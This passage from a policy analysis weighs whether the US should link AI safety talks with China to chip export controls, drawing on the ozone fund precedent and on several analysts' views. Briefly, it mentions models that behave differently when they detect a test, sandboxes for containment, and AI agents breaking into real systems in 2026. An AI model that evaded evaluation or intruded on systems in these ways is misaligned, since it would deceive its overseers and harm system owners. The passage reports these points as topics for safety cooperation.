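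The parties also wrote the linkage into the treaty. Under Article 5, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the effective delivery of money and technology. China's public texts on AI contain no condition this explicit. The fund turned a deal that looked like a loss to China and India into one worth signing, as in the first situation above. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in these chemicals with those that stayed outside.

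AI differs in several ways, most of all in what the money buys. The fund pays factories to stop using the dangerous substance. Selling advanced chips to China in return for safety promises would supply more of what creates the danger, as if the parties had paid countries in CFCs for complying. A closer AI equivalent would pay for testing laboratories, trained inspectors and secure computer systems.

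The fund could also calculate how much to pay, because engineers could compare the cost of two coolants, and substitutes for most uses existed or soon followed. Nobody has a comparable figure for the extra cost of building AI safely, and researchers do not yet know how to make the most powerful systems reliably safe.

Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for CFCs. CFCs end up in the air, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A company that trains a dangerous model in secret leaves no such trace, though large data centres use noticeable amounts of electricity.

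In 1990 China was a poor country asking for help with refrigerator technology, which has little military value. In 2026 it is America's closest competitor in AI and offers capacity building to others. The ozone fund is therefore a precedent for giving developing countries aid in return for safety commitments, as a future version of the UN's proposed AI fund might do. It gives little support to trading chips for China's safety commitments.

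### Should Washington trade anything?

Most analysts who have written about the dialogue think the chip controls should stay out of it, including some who disagree completely about whether the controls work.

In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urges the administration to reject any agreement that weakens controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology that could help China's military and intelligence services. He also doubts that guardrails would meaningfully constrain China unless somebody can verify and enforce them. This is a strong argument against trading chips for a promise, because China would already have the chips if it broke the promise. It is a weaker argument against talking, because an incident channel gives China no technology and the United States would lose very little if Beijing never used it.

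McGuire goes further and would tighten the controls while the two sides talk. He thinks China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, so Washington should widen its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American AI and to fear being caught if it cheated. He treats the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as a special case that does not show China would accept limits on AI development.

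The events of 2026 neither confirm nor refute McGuire's argument. China accepted the incident channel while it was close behind the United States, but the channel does not limit what China can build. His plan also faces a practical difficulty, because the gap has been closing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in the autumn, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of a lead in months, but the trend suggests that his plan would need much stricter controls than those in place while the gap narrowed. He would answer that the existing rules are full of loopholes. The rule of 16 November on overseas data centres closed one of the biggest, and it is too early to see the effect.

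Anthropic made a related argument in the policy memo that Paul Triolo criticised, saying that if Chinese models caught up, firms on both sides would feel more pressure to release models quickly, with less time for safety work. Domino Theory sets the memo beside the opposite view of Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations. He calls the controls "an act of aggression", notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. He is the clearest American supporter of such a trade. But if the controls have achieved little, removing them may be worth little to Beijing, and Washington could not get much in return.

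MacCarthy agrees with Mallaby that the controls do not work but would not trade them away. In November he called them "a policy of the past", because Chinese authorities do not want to depend on chips that Washington can cut off and would rather accept a gap in training power while Huawei improves. In his view, the controls therefore only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. The small H200 deliveries support his account of Beijing's preferences, but not of those of the Chinese companies that wanted the chips. McGuire estimates that China would make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, which would leave a large gap for Huawei to close.

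MacCarthy and Schonander still want the two subjects kept apart. They reject a bargain in which China would get stronger chips for restraining its open-source models. They also warn that if American officials used safety talks to push China away from open models, Beijing would see the talks as an indirect way to hold back its industry. This kind of American linkage gets less attention than Chinese linkage, but it could do similar damage.

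Sheehan gives the best reason not to offer China benefits in exchange for work on AI safety. Making AI safe is difficult, continuing work that needs people who want to do it, and a government that does it as a "half-hearted concession" will do it badly. In the first situation above, suppose a safety deal that China carried out reluctantly were worth +1 to the United States instead of +3. The package would then leave Washington at −1, and it should refuse. The objection is weaker for commitments that others can easily observe, such as answering a phone line or publishing a test, because reluctance matters less when failure is obvious.

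Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange warnings and methods without making one side's effort depend on the other's. This needs no side payment, but it might fail when a measure is good for the world and bad for the country that has to take it, which is where a side payment is most useful. He accepts that the approach may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

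### Talking without trust

Chinese scholars have mostly argued for starting small. Sun Chenghao thinks an alert system needs no prior trust, and he does not ask for access to chips first. Neither does Xiao, deputy director of Sun's research centre, who would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and expand them into a fuller crisis system.

Xiao makes a milder request, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, because technical cooperation needs a minimum of political confidence. This is a soft form of linkage, since it asks for a pause and leaves existing controls in place. China has attended meetings after such restrictions several times, so a pause is not necessary to get its officials to attend, though it may affect how much they say. A pause of a few weeks would be a small concession for Washington, but it could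 give Beijing a reason to schedule talks whenever it expected a new rule.

The main reply to Sun is that governments can set up a channel without trust and still not use it. Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that such a channel is easily within reach but questioned whether governments would use it effectively. Sheehan suggests that talks can at least build confidence that the other side understands the danger. An American expert cannot verify a Chinese official's statement that his government takes a risk seriously, but will often learn from a few hours of questions whether anyone has thought about it.

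Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, values the talks for a similar reason. She told an audience in July that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" and called it self-preservation (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By this argument, the United States gains something even if China only complains about chips, because it would learn from the complaints which restrictions hurt.

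Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. That remark would give a Chinese official good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements and leave the engineers at home. If each side attends mainly to learn about the other, both will reveal as little as they can. At the Brookings event that China Daily reported, speakers suggested subjects that might avoid this problem. The limited sharing that Kyle Chan proposed could start with incidents that are already public. Sheehan mentioned how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes, or isolated computer systems, that really contain risky experiments. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control, since the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control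 talks need.

### Limits of the comparison

The seven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Xi led China in all of them, many of the same officials took part, and each side remembered what the other had done last time. So a pattern across them may reflect the habits of a few people.

The rejected "chips for safety" deal of 2024 is also hard to classify because the negotiations were private. If Chinese officials made a firm offer in Geneva and Washington turned it down, the Geneva case would belong with the conditions in the table. Proposals that failed in private are the least likely to become public, so the record probably makes linkage look milder than it was.

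Nobody can observe how the same talks would have gone without the linkage, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. If China had never mentioned chips in Geneva, the delegations might have agreed on a list of shared risks, or the Chinese side might have found no reason to come. The closest comparison is between Geneva, where chips came up, and September 2026, when chips were not part of the AI talks and the governments agreed on more.

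The comparison doesn't settle the matter because much else had changed by then, and any of these changes could have made the second round of talks more productive, whether or not chips were on the agenda. The two governments had a trade truce and a working channel between Bessent and He. Models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into real systems. Chinese researchers had also done more work on extreme risks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's.
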